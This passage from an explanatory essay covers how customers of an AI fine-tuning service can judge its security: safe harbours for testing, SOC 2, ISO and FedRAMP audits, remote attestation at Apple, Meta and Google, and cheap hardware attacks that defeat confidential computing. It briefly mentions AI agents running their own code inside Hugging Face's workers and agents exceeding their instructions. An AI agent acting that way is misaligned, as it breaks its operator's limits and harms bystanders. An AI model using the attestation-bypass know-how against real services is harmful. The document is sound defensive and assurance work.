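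| Open the law firm's private adapter | Tarn and the law firm |
| Break out of Tarn's virtual machine | The GPU cloud |
| Read the data of another GPU-cloud customer | That customer |

The last test would prove a failure of isolation most directly, but the GPU cloud usually can't authorize it alone, because its contracts require it to keep customers' data private. It can instead give the tester two accounts. If the tester can get from one into the other, isolation has failed, and a successful test puts only the tester's own data at risk.

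In SemiAnalysis's study of GPU clouds, Nanos and colleagues attacked a second tenant account that the provider had supplied. When a network query returned other customers' names, they stopped there and told the provider what to change.

They were less restrained with the shared monitoring database, where their queries covered every tenant, including the intelligence agency. One query for a tenant they controlled might have proved the same flaw. The provider may have welcomed the broader queries, but the agency had not agreed to them.

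SemiAnalysis gave each provider 90 days to fix a problem before publication and says no deadline expired. One provider's marketing team twice asked it to remove or soften a sentence in an earlier article about visible machines. SemiAnalysis kept the finding and corrected the month of the test.

When providers were slow, silent or hostile, SemiAnalysis gave the details to their investors and their current and prospective customers. Customers have a good claim to know that others might read their data. The case for telling investors is weaker because they have no data at stake and mainly add pressure. Each extra person who knows about an unrepaired flaw also makes a leak more likely. Anthropic's rules would forbid telling either group without written confirmation, but a researcher who accepts such a rule has little recourse if the provider never replies. Nanos and colleagues say that every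 case ended well for everyone involved, though they acknowledge that this is their own view.

Most GPU clouds publish no rules for security testing. Together was the only one Nanos and colleagues knew of that paid bounties. The others offered at best a file with a contact address for reports, which doesn't give researchers permission to test. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle publish scopes and safe-harbour terms for their clouds, and Microsoft and Google pay six-figure sums for the most serious flaws.

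Published rules help only if the company follows them. Nanos and colleagues report that the chipmaker AMD denied a researcher $10,000 by changing its bounty rules retroactively, and imposed a 124-day embargo. Anthropic's rules guard against retroactive changes by keeping each report under the policy in force when the researcher submitted it.

### The case for wider safe harbours

Legal risk discourages the researchers who would report a flaw much more than the criminals who would exploit it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want governments and AI developers to protect good-faith safety research and auditing, provided auditors follow established best practice. They also want to avoid a "liability gap", in which nobody is held responsible for the harm a test causes.

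Some providers fear getting too many worthless reports, which language models can now write in minutes. Security teams have told Nanos and colleagues that human reviewers are already overwhelmed. In its bug bounty, Anthropic closes false or purely theoretical reports from AI tools and requires a working demonstration. When it reports flaws in other people's software, it aims to have a person review each report and to send no more than the maintainers can handle. But a safe harbour only protects researchers from legal action. It doesn't oblige Tarn to pay for every report or answer each one at length, so the volume of worthless reports is a better argument for strict submission rules than for keeping research illegal.

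Demanding a working demonstration pushes researchers to exploit flaws that they could otherwise have described from a version number. On shared machines, this adds to the risk for other customers.

Extortion is a more serious worry. Someone who steals data could call the theft research and ask for a "reward". Anthropic's safe harbour excludes anyone who makes a report conditional on payment or threatens irresponsible disclosure, and a law could do the same. A publication deadline also puts pressure on the provider, but a researcher who sets one to get a flaw fixed isn't asking for money to keep quiet, as an extortionist is.

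I find the objection about bystanders hardest to answer, because no agreement between Tarn and a researcher can waive the rights of Tarn's customers. A test might crash a shared server or expose the law firm's documents, and an AI agent can go beyond its instructions faster than its operator can stop it. A safe harbour could protect the researcher from prosecution for the access itself but still let the firm claim for any damage. That would close the liability gap, but it might deter researchers who have no insurance.

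GPU clouds could reduce the risk by renting researchers pairs of test accounts, with written permission to attack one from the other. Tests that might crash the host would need a machine with no other customers on it. The provider would have to configure that machine exactly like its ordinary ones, or researchers would learn little about the machines that Tarn rents.

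## Audit reports and certificates

The law firm will probably ask whether someone has already examined Tarn rather than arrange its own attack on the company, and Tarn will send an audit report or a certificate. Either document is useful only if it provides assurance, which means an independent party's conclusion about a stated scope, at a stated level of confidence. The statement "Tarn is secure" provides no assurance, even from an independent auditor, because the auditor hasn't specified which parts of Tarn they examined or how thoroughly.

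An audit systematically compares what a provider does with a set of criteria, using evidence that the auditor collects. In a penetration test, hired testers try to break in. They can prove that a flaw exists, but if they find none, they may have run out of time. A certificate states that a provider passed an audit and usually includes none of the evidence. Many customers also send providers a questionnaire. The provider writes the answers itself, so they are not assurance, although a false answer may give the customer grounds to sue.

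Auditors commonly give one of two levels of assurance. With limited assurance, they report only that they noticed nothing seriously wrong. With reasonable assurance, they have tested enough to state that the provider met the criteria in all important respects, though they still don't claim to have found every flaw.

### What the standards examine

For a SOC 2 report, the provider describes its system and lists its own controls, such as a manager's approval of each new staff account. An independent accounting firm then judges these controls against criteria published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the provider can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the correctness of processing. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on a single date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor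 also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months, often by checking samples of records. Tarn may leave its GPU cloud's controls out of its report and refer readers to the GPU cloud's own report.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for how a company manages information security, including how it identifies risks, decides what to do about them and reviews its own work. Auditors from a certification body read documents, interview staff and sample records. The certificate lasts three years, with smaller annual audits in between. The company chooses which services and offices the certificate covers, and explains which of the standard's 93 reference controls it applies. ISO 42001, published in 2023, uses the same method for AI. Auditors ask how the company assesses an AI system's effects on people, where the training data comes from and who is responsible for the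 system.

FedRAMP certifies cloud services for US federal agencies. Its older route, Rev5, uses a long catalogue of controls, and its newer one, 20x, uses Key Security Indicators, which describe outcomes a provider should achieve. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that four classes have replaced the three former impact levels. FedRAMP also now uses the term "certification" instead of "authorization" to avoid confusion with an agency's separate approval of a service.

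FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires an independent assessment at least once a year for services in classes B, C and D. On the Rev5 route, the assessor must check a core list of controls every year and all the others at least once every three years. On the 20x route, the assessor must check every indicator every year. Providers may use representative samples if they document and explain them. For class A, the yearly assessment is optional, and according to Schellman, an audit firm, a provider can use an existing SOC 2 report to show that its security is reasonably mature. A customer who hears that Tarn is "FedRAMP certified" should therefore ask which class it holds.

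### A fault that all of them could miss

Tarn could hold every one of these certificates and still have a fault that exposes one customer's files to another. Suppose Tarn lets customers download the converted version of their training file. The download program has a key to every customer's files. It checks that the user is logged in, but not that the file belongs to that user. A competitor who learns the law firm's job number can then download the firm's examples.

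| Certificate or report | What the auditor may see at Tarn | How the fault could survive |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Tarn requires logins and approves staff accounts | The auditor considers these controls well designed and doesn't examine the download program |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Six months of records show that these controls worked | The competitor logs in normally, so no control fails |
| ISO 27001 | Tarn has listed the risk that customers might read each other's data | Tarn names logins as the remedy, and the auditor accepts this |
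| ISO 42001 | Tarn has assessed its models' effects and recorded where its data comes from | The auditor examines how Tarn manages AI, not how it serves files |
| FedRAMP | Tests show that the download program refuses strangers | The assessor tests with only one customer account, or fine-tuning is outside the certified service |

A careful auditor could find the fault under any of these standards. FedRAMP assessors are the most likely to find it, because they must check that protections work, and the yearly Rev5 list includes penetration testing. Someone with two customer accounts could test for the fault in minutes by trying to download one account's file while logged in to the other. The law firm would therefore learn more by asking whether anyone has run that test than from the number of certificates Tarn holds.

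Sampling makes rare faults easy to miss. If a share p of events is faulty and the auditor checks n of them at random, the chance of seeing no faulty event is about (1 − p)ⁿ. When 10% of Tarn's permission changes skip the required approval, a sample of 25 has only a 7% chance of missing the problem. When one dangerous change is hidden among 400, the same sample has a 94% chance of missing it. Sampling is therefore a good way to test whether staff follow a routine, but it is unlikely to find the one permission that an intruder needs. An auditor who sampled from the list of approved changes could never find the administrator rights that Fell's engineer granted by hand, because they would not be on the list.

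### The accusations against Delve

A certificate is even weaker evidence of security if nobody did the work behind it. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that in March an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a startup that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 and of sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without properly checking them. Delve disputed the claims and attributed similarities between its customers' reports to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

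These remain allegations, and they don't establish that any particular AI company's certificate was false or that its customers' data leaked. Delve's explanation is plausible for similar wording, since auditors reuse descriptions of common controls, but it would be much less plausible for identical test results at different companies. Customers usually can't compare test results across companies, because providers share SOC 2 reports privately. IANS warns that legal responsibility for a flawed certificate may fall on the companies that relied on it, so a provider that bought one in good faith could still face claims from its customers.

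### FedRAMP's machine-readable evidence

FedRAMP divides an assessment into verification, which checks that the provider did what it documented, and validation, which checks that what it did has the intended effect. If Tarn claims that a firewall blocks certain traffic, the assessor first confirms that the firewall rules exist, preferably by seeing how Tarn deploys them from its infrastructure code. The assessor then looks for evidence that the firewall blocks that traffic. FedRAMP tells assessors to examine the measures themselves, including the underlying code where appropriate, and not just documents or screenshots.

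Providers submit much of their evidence in JSON, a text format that programs can read. For class B, FedRAMP (2026) requires an overview, a record of security decisions, and a real or example copy of the report on the service's continuing certification. Under FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026), providers issue this report every three months. FedRAMP publishes the format that each JSON file must follow, which allows a program to reject a file with a missing field. A correctly formatted file can still contain a false statement, so FedRAMP (2026) holds the provider accountable for accuracy, even when a third party supplied the information.

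The format matters because it makes frequent checks practical. *Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025), a report by a participant in the 20x pilot, describes the older process as manual and too slow to keep up with modern cloud development. The pilot's rules, in FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, required providers to check their machines every three or seven days, depending on the level. Assessors had to judge whether these checks covered the whole service. At Fell, such a check would have caught the engineer's change within a week, but only if it covered the live cluster's permissions.

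Several indicators in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) address weaknesses that the agents exploited at Hugging Face. Providers must keep reviewing whether each user or device can access only what it needs, whether an intruder could easily move between systems, and whether configurations have drifted. However, the provider decides what each program needs. Tarn could claim that its download program needs a key to every customer's files, and only an assessor who challenged this claim would discover the fault.

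In its review of the pilot, FedRAMP said the new approach had freed security teams from "the tyranny of checkbox compliance", but the final rules may bring some of it back. FedRAMP's guidance for assessors acknowledges that they must assess each of the hundreds of items the rules add, although it expects most to be quick. Schellman considers JSON documents the biggest bottleneck for providers switching from Rev5. Formatting evidence also takes engineers' time away from testing.

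It is too early to know whether services certified under 20x have fewer breaches. Applications for classes B and C opened only on August 31, 2026, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). Customers will also keep seeing the older Rev5 certificates, because FedRAMP will accept new Rev5 certifications until June 2027 and keep existing ones active until at least the end of 2028.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise and API platform have FedRAMP authorization at the Moderate level. Federal agencies can review the FedRAMP package for the scope of the assessment and the supported features. An agency that wants to fine-tune a model should check that fine-tuning is one of those features. FedRAMP had earlier put ChatGPT Enterprise on a list of AI services for priority treatment, noting that it "guarantees data separation and protection". But OpenAI had not yet completed its first 20x authorization,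 so the note is not evidence that an assessor had tested the separation.

### The case for deeper audits

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues argued that AI companies need deeper audits than they currently undergo. They wrote about developers of the most capable closed models, not companies that only host fine-tuning, but most of the argument also applies to Tarn. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that in the same month Brundage launched AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits. He therefore has an interest in the conclusion, though the reasoning can be judged separately.

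The argument starts from customers, insurers and governments, who depend on AI services but cannot inspect them. They need justified trust, meaning trust that rests on good evidence. An audit can create unjustified trust if checklists replace real testing. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) warns that companies can prepare for fixed tests, as Volkswagen did when it designed cars to meet emissions standards only during regulators' tests. Brundage and colleagues recognize this danger and want auditors to attack systems creatively and choose their own methods. That would help at Tarn, where the download fault may not be on anyone's checklist, but it would make companies' results harder to compare.

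Their next premise is that publishing more information can't replace audits, because many details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. A full map of Tarn's network would help attackers, and few of the law firm's staff could evaluate it. But if the firm receives only a redacted conclusion, it can't check the auditor's work and has to trust the auditor instead of Tarn. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and having the auditor confirm that the public summary is fair. They cite METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which read the unredacted version of a safety document and commented publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. Such a review protects readers from a misleading summary, but not from an auditor who overlooked the fault.

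An evaluator and a provider can sometimes run a test without revealing their secrets to each other. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an August evaluation in which AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a protected computing environment. Google did not see the test questions, and AVERI did not see the model's weights. This was progress, since in January Brundage and colleagues knew of such evaluations only on small systems that were not in production. However, AVERI tested how the model answered safety prompts, not whether Google keeps each customer's data separate.

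Another premise is that companies should not evaluate their own work. A Tarn employee who finds the download fault a week before the company signs a large contract will be under pressure to call it minor. But Tarn would normally choose and pay its outside auditor too. Anderljung and colleagues cite Enron, an American energy company whose auditors failed to report its fraud, partly because they were not independent of its management. Brundage and colleagues would limit how much an auditor can earn from one client and require disclosure of financial ties. They also discuss having insurers, regulators or an industry fund pay for audits, but they don't recommend a model because there is little evidence about how well the alternatives work.

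Anderljung and colleagues point out that a company can also influence an audit by controlling its scope, the auditor's access and who sees the results, so changing who pays would still leave Tarn with these options. FedRAMP supervises the assessors. According to FedRAMP (2026), they must keep their accreditation, and they lose their recognized status if FedRAMP rejects their plan for correcting problems. That gives them a reason to be thorough even when the client would prefer otherwise.

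Brundage and colleagues conclude from these premises that independent experts need deep and secure access to private information. There may be too few such experts, as the paper estimates that only a few hundred people work full time on independent safety assessments of the most capable models. A shortage would matter less for Tarn, because most of the faults at Hugging Face and the GPU clouds were ordinary cloud-security mistakes. Conventional security auditing is mature, as the paper acknowledges, but expertise is scarcer in areas specific to AI, such as protecting model weights.

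### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit. At higher levels, auditors see more and take less on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What readers must still assume | Feasibility, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with API access and some private documents | Most of what the company says about itself is true | Already possible |
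| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with internal records, staff interviews and partial access to the models' internals | The parts not examined resemble those that were, and nobody is deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access and continuous monitoring | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
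| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with several independent teams, unannounced inspections and checks of the hardware | Nobody has invented a wholly new way to evade the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

Only AAL-1 had been tried when the paper appeared. AAL-2 depended partly on better ways to protect companies' secrets, and AVERI's August evaluation suggests these are improving. But that evaluation covered a single model, so it doesn't show that auditors can examine a whole company at this level yet. The paper's very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. Even AAL-1 could be too expensive for a small company like Tarn, which could buy a two-account penetration test for far less.

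An AAL-1 auditor might spend three weeks testing Tarn's chat API, correctly conclude that it is well protected, and never look at the download program. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to treat a finding about one part as if it covered the whole company. Their example is a developer with a well-designed public API but poorly protected storage for its model weights. An AAL-2 auditor would also interview engineers and examine internal records, and would be more likely to ask which programs can open customers' files.

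### Why findings expire

An audit finding describes the service at the time of the audit, and Brundage and colleagues warn that it can become misleading within days or weeks. Tarn's download program could pass a two-account test in March, and an engineer could accidentally remove the ownership check in April. If a SOC 2 Type 2 report covers January to June, the auditor has tested nothing since June, though Tarn may still be sending the report to customers the following spring. Providers often cover the gap with a letter from management stating that nothing important has changed, but this letter, like the answers to a questionnaire, is an unverified claim by the provider.

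Brundage and colleagues suggest checking each part of a company as often as it tends to change. Auditors would review governance once or twice a year, examine major releases and incidents as they happen, and use automated monitoring for configuration. Each finding would also list the conditions it depends on and lapse if one changed. At Tarn, the finding that customers can't download each other's files might depend on the digest of the download program's image and the permissions of its storage key. If either changed, the finding would lapse until someone repeated the test.

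Retesting would be easy for one program but burdensome for a service that updates many images every week. Tarn and its auditor would have to agree in advance which changes were important enough to suspend a finding. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no consensus on this yet.

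## Remote attestation as proof of which software is running

If Tarn replaces its download program the day after an audit, the law firm cannot tell. With remote attestation, the firm's own software could check what Tarn's server is running each time it connects. The server's hardware signs a statement of which software the server has started. Tarn's administrators should be unable to forge this statement, even if they control the rest of the cluster.

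### From start-up to the first prompt

A hash, such as the digest of a container image, is a fingerprint computed from a file's contents. A signing key is a private key used to create signatures that anyone with the matching public key can check.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is part of a computer that the hardware shields from the rest of the machine, including its administrators. On servers it is often a whole virtual machine with encrypted memory, called a confidential virtual machine. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX both provide this. A transparency log is a public list of hashes. An operator can add entries to it, but outsiders would notice if anyone removed or changed one.

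A typical check has five steps:

1. As the server starts, its hardware hashes the software. The result is called the measurement, m.
2. The software creates a key pair. The private key never leaves the TEE, and the public key, p, lets others send it encrypted data.
3. The user's device sends a random number, n. The chip signs a statement that contains m, a hash of p, and n.
4. The device checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that n is the number it just sent, and that m is in the transparency log.
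5. If everything matches, the device uses p to set up an encrypted connection and sends the data. Otherwise it sends nothing.

In simplified form, the chip's signing key k produces the signature

s = Sign(k, m ‖ H(p) ‖ n),

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins the items together. Without H(p), an attacker could pass on a genuine server's statement together with a key of their own. Without n, an attacker could reuse an old statement.

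Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated in October 2026) describes how one short measurement can cover a great deal of software. The processor measures the firmware, the kernel and a small start-up file system. The start-up files contain the hash of the main file system, and the main file system contains a program that checks everything the server loads later. Changing a file at any level makes a check fail or changes the measurement.

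Researchers can't learn what software does from its hash in a log, so they also need the software itself, and preferably its source code. If the build is reproducible, an outsider can repeat it and compare the resulting hash with the one in the log. Otherwise, researchers have to examine the machine code, which is slower and makes a hidden function easier to miss.

### What outsiders can check at Apple

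Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. According to *Private Cloud Compute*, the user's device encrypts each request only for servers whose measurements match a release in a public log. Apple's load balancers never have the keys to decrypt it. The servers have no general-purpose logging and no remote shell, through which an administrator could run commands.

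Researchers can check much of this themselves because Apple publishes the software image of every production release, though it publishes source code only for selected components. MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) describes tools for inspecting these images, testing the log's consistency and running a release on a Mac. A researcher can confirm that an image has the hash in the log, look for a remote shell, and see which records can leave the server. They can also study the iPhone's software to check whether it rejects servers that are missing from the log.

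People may start relying on the software before outsiders have inspected it. Apple allows itself up to 90 days between logging a release and publishing it, and phones may send data to that release in the meantime. Apple could not later deny having approved the release, which strongly deters a deliberate back door but doesn't protect anyone from an accidental flaw during that period.

Outsiders can't check the hardware in the same way. Apple says it takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the machine, then inspects it again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple also commissioned an independent examination of its controls over provisioning (preparing servers for use). These checks provide useful evidence about the hardware, but not about how the servers handle prompts.

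Apple also tries to limit what an attacker could gain from a single compromised server. Another company's relay hides the user's network address, and each device encrypts its request for only a few servers. If the device chooses r of N servers without regard to who the user is, one compromised server can read at most about r/N of all requests. For example, if each device chose 10 of 10,000 servers, that would be about 0.1%. The attacker also can't choose whose requests the server can read. Users still have to trust that Apple and the relay company don't share their records with each other.

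In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google Cloud, using NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors with TDX. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish all the software that runs there too, and to keep a tamper-evident ledger of the hardware. Apple planned to phase in the protections during a summer preview, so the first users did not have all of them.

### Google's and Meta's services

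Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp users summarize messages or get writing help without, in principle, showing the messages to Meta. Google's Private AI Compute does similar work for phones.

| | Apple | Meta | Google, as audited in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the attestation | The user's device | The user's device | Google's internal systems |
| Where the hashes are | Apple's append-only log | A simple log that Cloudflare maintains | A ledger that Google publishes |
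| Who can inspect the software | Anyone | Researchers whom Meta considers eligible | Auditors, with wider access planned |

*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 100-person-day review that the security company NCC Group did for Google. The reviewers found that the user's phone trusts a fixed Google key, and that a central Google system verifies the server's attestation before the server can use that key. This protects users well against a rogue administrator. But Google as a whole could approve a modified server that copied users' data, and the phone would accept it.

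Anderson and colleagues consider this power unavoidable because Google designs the chips that process the data. That argument is only partly convincing. Users have to trust whoever makes the hardware, but Apple also makes its own chips, and its devices still check the software against a public log. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence, and it describes the audit of its first release as a foundation for deeper independent verification.

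The audit excluded the AMD-based platform on which part of the service runs. To check that crashes did not save users' data, the auditors only watched over a shared screen as Google crashed the programs. They also had to rely on Google's assurance that error messages never contained private data.

Meta's design gives users more direct evidence, but its first version had serious faults. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) reports 28 issues, eight of them of high severity, from a security review that took 12 weeks of work. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains several of them. The servers loaded some settings after the hardware had taken its measurement, so a malicious insider could have used them to run other code without changing the measurement. Users' devices accepted the patch level that the firmware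 reported, so compromised firmware could have reported a false one. The signed statement contained no random number from the user's device, so an attacker who broke into one server could have reused its statement indefinitely.

Meta fixed 16 issues completely and four partly before the launch, and the remaining eight were of low or informational severity. Because of these fixes, the findings are poor evidence that the current service is unsafe, but they are still good evidence that a service can pass an attestation check while having a serious vulnerability. heise online's *Writing Help* adds that the service initially had no security checks on its GPUs. After comparing this audit with a separate one by NCC Group (2025), heise online concludes that users still depend on assumptions of trust.

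GPUs are a particular difficulty because many AI models need them and their protections are newer than those of CPUs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), a study of NVIDIA's confidential computing, finds the system hard to analyse because NVIDIA keeps some components inside the GPU or distributes them only as machine code, and because data moves between CPU and GPU by several paths. Meta acknowledges that its NVIDIA Hopper GPUs don't encrypt their own memory or the fast links between them. It considers both hard to tap because of their speed, and the memory also because it is inside the chip package.

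### A verified program can still be unsafe

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, states that attestation "proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct." Someone must still judge whether the code is secure.

Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw that one of the security company's researchers found in how PCC's code handled file paths. Apple paid a $150,000 bounty for the finding. A server running a logged release with such a flaw still passes attestation, because it is running exactly the software that Apple approved. Publishing the software did help, because outsiders could search it for flaws.

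Similarly, Hugging Face's dataset workers would have passed attestation in July 2026, since they were running the program the company intended. The measurement would have stayed the same after the agents began running their own code inside the workers, unless the system blocked or measured code that arrived after start-up. Apple's servers are designed to block such code.

Attestation can also fail if an attacker redirects the connection. The hash of p is supposed to tie the signed statement to the connection, so that a device can't verify one server and send its data to another. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar tested seven ways of making this tie, and none prevented an attacker from diverting a connection to a compromised machine. The attack is possible because the device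 checks which software the server runs, but not which server it is. The affected systems included Meta's.

Attestation also does not cover the services around the protected program. When a WhatsApp user's question needs current information, the model in the TEE can send a web search in readable form to Meta, which passes it to a search company. Meta limits each search to 100 characters and each prompt to five searches, and shows users the searches it sent. These limits are reasonable, but a 100-character search can still include a person's name and diagnosis.

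At Fell, the competitor whose engineer manually gave a program too many permissions, attestation of the training program would not reveal the change. Kubernetes stores permissions separately from the program, so the measurement would stay the same. Fell would have to also measure the cluster's permissions, or keep the data inside a TEE that even a cluster administrator can't open.

Finally, users have to trust the hardware maker. *AMD SEV-SNP* lists what users must trust AMD to provide, including chips without back doors, firmware without exploitable flaws and safe storage of the company's root keys. Meta excludes collusion with its hardware vendors from the threats it tries to stop.

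### Attacks on the hardware that signs

In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat these protections cheaply with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between the processor and the memory. The costs of the first two attacks in the table come from Keysight (2025). The others come from *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), first disclosed in October 2025, and *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026).

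| Attack | Disclosed | Cost of equipment | What it defeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | Under $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with older DDR4 memory |
| WireTap | 2025 | About $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with current DDR5 memory |
| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory |

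SGX is an older Intel technology that protects a single program. TEE.fail and DDRop also require control of the server's software. According to Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, TEE.fail takes three minutes. A stranger on the internet can't carry out these attacks, but a technician at a GPU cloud might.

Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel attestation key from a fully updated machine and could then sign false statements for software running without any protection. This let them present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, without having to break NVIDIA's GPU protections directly. The AI workloads they ran then appeared to be inside the TEE when they were outside it.

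Intel and AMD did not dispute the results but declined to treat them as flaws. Intel (2025) replied to the first two attacks that it had never promised its memory encryption would fully protect against people with physical access. It did not plan to issue a CVE, though it said an optional mode on newer processors helps against Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) took the same position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no mitigations because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks.

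The replies are consistent with the companies' technical documents. They are harder to reconcile with the idea that confidential computing protects data from the cloud provider, because the provider has physical access to the machines. Chuang and colleagues point out that the designers assumed a trustworthy data centre, while many customers use TEEs to avoid trusting the operator. If Tarn rented confidential virtual machines, attestation would protect the law firm better against Tarn's staff, who can't touch the hardware, than against the GPU cloud's staff.

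*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the TEE.fail and Battering RAM attacks to a form of encryption in which the same data at the same address always looks the same once encrypted. Software updates can't change this, so a repair may need new chips. A partial remedy is to check who has the machine. A device can accept statements only from processors on a list that a reputable data centre has confirmed, which makes a key from a server in an attacker's possession useless. Meta now logs the identities of its approved machines for this purpose.

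The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop was the first attack to tamper with an up-to-date system running Intel's TDX rather than only read from it. After one brief visit to install the board, an attacker can work entirely through software and make a malicious virtual machine pass as a trusted one. PCC on Google Cloud relies on TDX, but Apple says that for sensitive components it requires evidence rooted in hardware from at least two independent vendors. A forged Intel statement alone should therefore not be enough for those components.

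Some recent attacks on AMD's technology don't require physical access at all:

- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract the secret from which AMD's first SEV-SNP processors derive their attestation keys.
- *Mior* (2026) shows that a malicious hypervisor can read protected memory and forge valid attestation statements.
- *SKYFALL* describes a leak of data from confidential virtual machines to privileged software on the same machine.

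These attacks are more worrying for Tarn's customers than an attack that requires a circuit board, because an intruder who took over the GPU cloud's host software could try them from anywhere.

### Why most large services don't offer it

Most large AI services give customers no attestation to check. The usual reasons are performance, debugging, abuse monitoring and the secrecy of model weights. Some of these are objections less to attestation than to Apple's additional promise to keep no data. A provider could attest to software that stores prompts for 30 days, and customers would at least know that their prompts were being stored.

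Performance is a moderate obstacle. Encrypting data between the processor and GPU takes time, and the largest models need many GPUs, whose links must also be protected. Meta expects newer NVIDIA hardware to encrypt these links. Meta also chooses, for privacy, not to keep cached results between requests, which makes responses slower. Google says its design can handle millions of queries per second with its most advanced models, which suggests that scale alone doesn't rule out protected hardware.

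The difficulty of debugging is a stronger reason, especially for a small company. Engineers normally log in to a failing server and read whatever they need. Apple had to remove the tools for doing this, and Meta exports only log lines that it has approved in advance. Tarn would have to log each emergency repair publicly before customers' software would accept it. Three of the world's largest companies have accepted such restrictions, but they can afford engineers to build replacement tools.

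The most serious objection to a service that keeps no records is that it hinders **abuse monitoring**. Google runs its safety filters inside protected environments, so a filter can block a harmful answer without showing the conversation to staff. But without records, an investigator can't search a month of requests for someone who split a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions, and anonymous connections make it hard to link those questions to one person. This matters more for the most capable models than for models that only summarize messages. The objection is weak against attestation itself, because the attested software could keep records and release them only under published conditions.

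**Secrecy of weights** is the weakest reason. Meta keeps its weights and system prompts private but logs their hashes, so outsiders can see that a model has changed without obtaining it. The law firm could use such a hash to confirm that Tarn was serving the right adapter, more directly than by comparing answers from month to month. The hardware can also help hide Tarn's adapters from the GPU cloud. Providers have a better case for keeping their serving software secret, because published images could reveal valuable engineering to competitors. Meta reduces that risk by admitting only eligible researchers, but this lets Meta decide who checks its claims.

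Apple and Meta also have an advantage over Tarn because they write the software on the user's device. Tarn's customers connect with their own programs, and ordinary web libraries don't check attestation statements. Tarn could supply a program that does, but unless the law firm had someone inspect that program, the firm would be trusting Tarn to check itself.

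## What publishing security practices would and would not reveal

Without attestation, the law firm has to judge Tarn largely by what Tarn publishes. That could be anything from a one-sentence promise to its cluster's configuration files, and length is a poor guide to how much a reader can learn.

### Six kinds of disclosure

A commitment is a promise about what a provider will or won't do. A list of controls names the protections the provider has adopted. An architecture description explains which programs the provider runs and how data moves between them, and configuration files specify the exact settings. Test findings describe what someone tried against the service and what happened. Incident reports describe how a real failure happened.

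| Tarn publishes | A reader can conclude | Still unknown | Who can check it | An attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment: "We never let one customer use another's adapter" | What Tarn has promised | Whether Tarn has done anything to keep the promise | Nobody directly, though a breach may expose a false promise | Nothing |
| List of controls: "We encrypt adapters and restrict access to them" | Which protections Tarn claims to have | Where they apply and how well Tarn has set them up | An auditor | Little, except a hint of what is missing |
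| Architecture: a diagram of the gateway, converter and adapter store | Which programs handle customers' data, and what customers share | The programs' permissions and versions | An auditor, and customers on a few points such as a shared cache | A list of programs worth attacking |
| Configuration files: manifests, roles and admission policies | Which permissions Tarn intended each program to have | Manual changes, and anything outside the files | Anyone can look for faults in the files, but comparing them with production takes access to the live cluster | Routes from one program to another, including any that Tarn has overlooked |
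| Test findings: "In March, testers with two accounts could not open each other's files" | That a particular attack failed at a particular time | Attacks nobody tried, and changes since March | Another tester, with Tarn's permission | Possible gaps in the testing |
| Incident report: how an intruder took over the converter | Which protections failed and which held | Whatever Tarn's logs missed | Other companies involved, and affected customers in part | A route to try against similar services |

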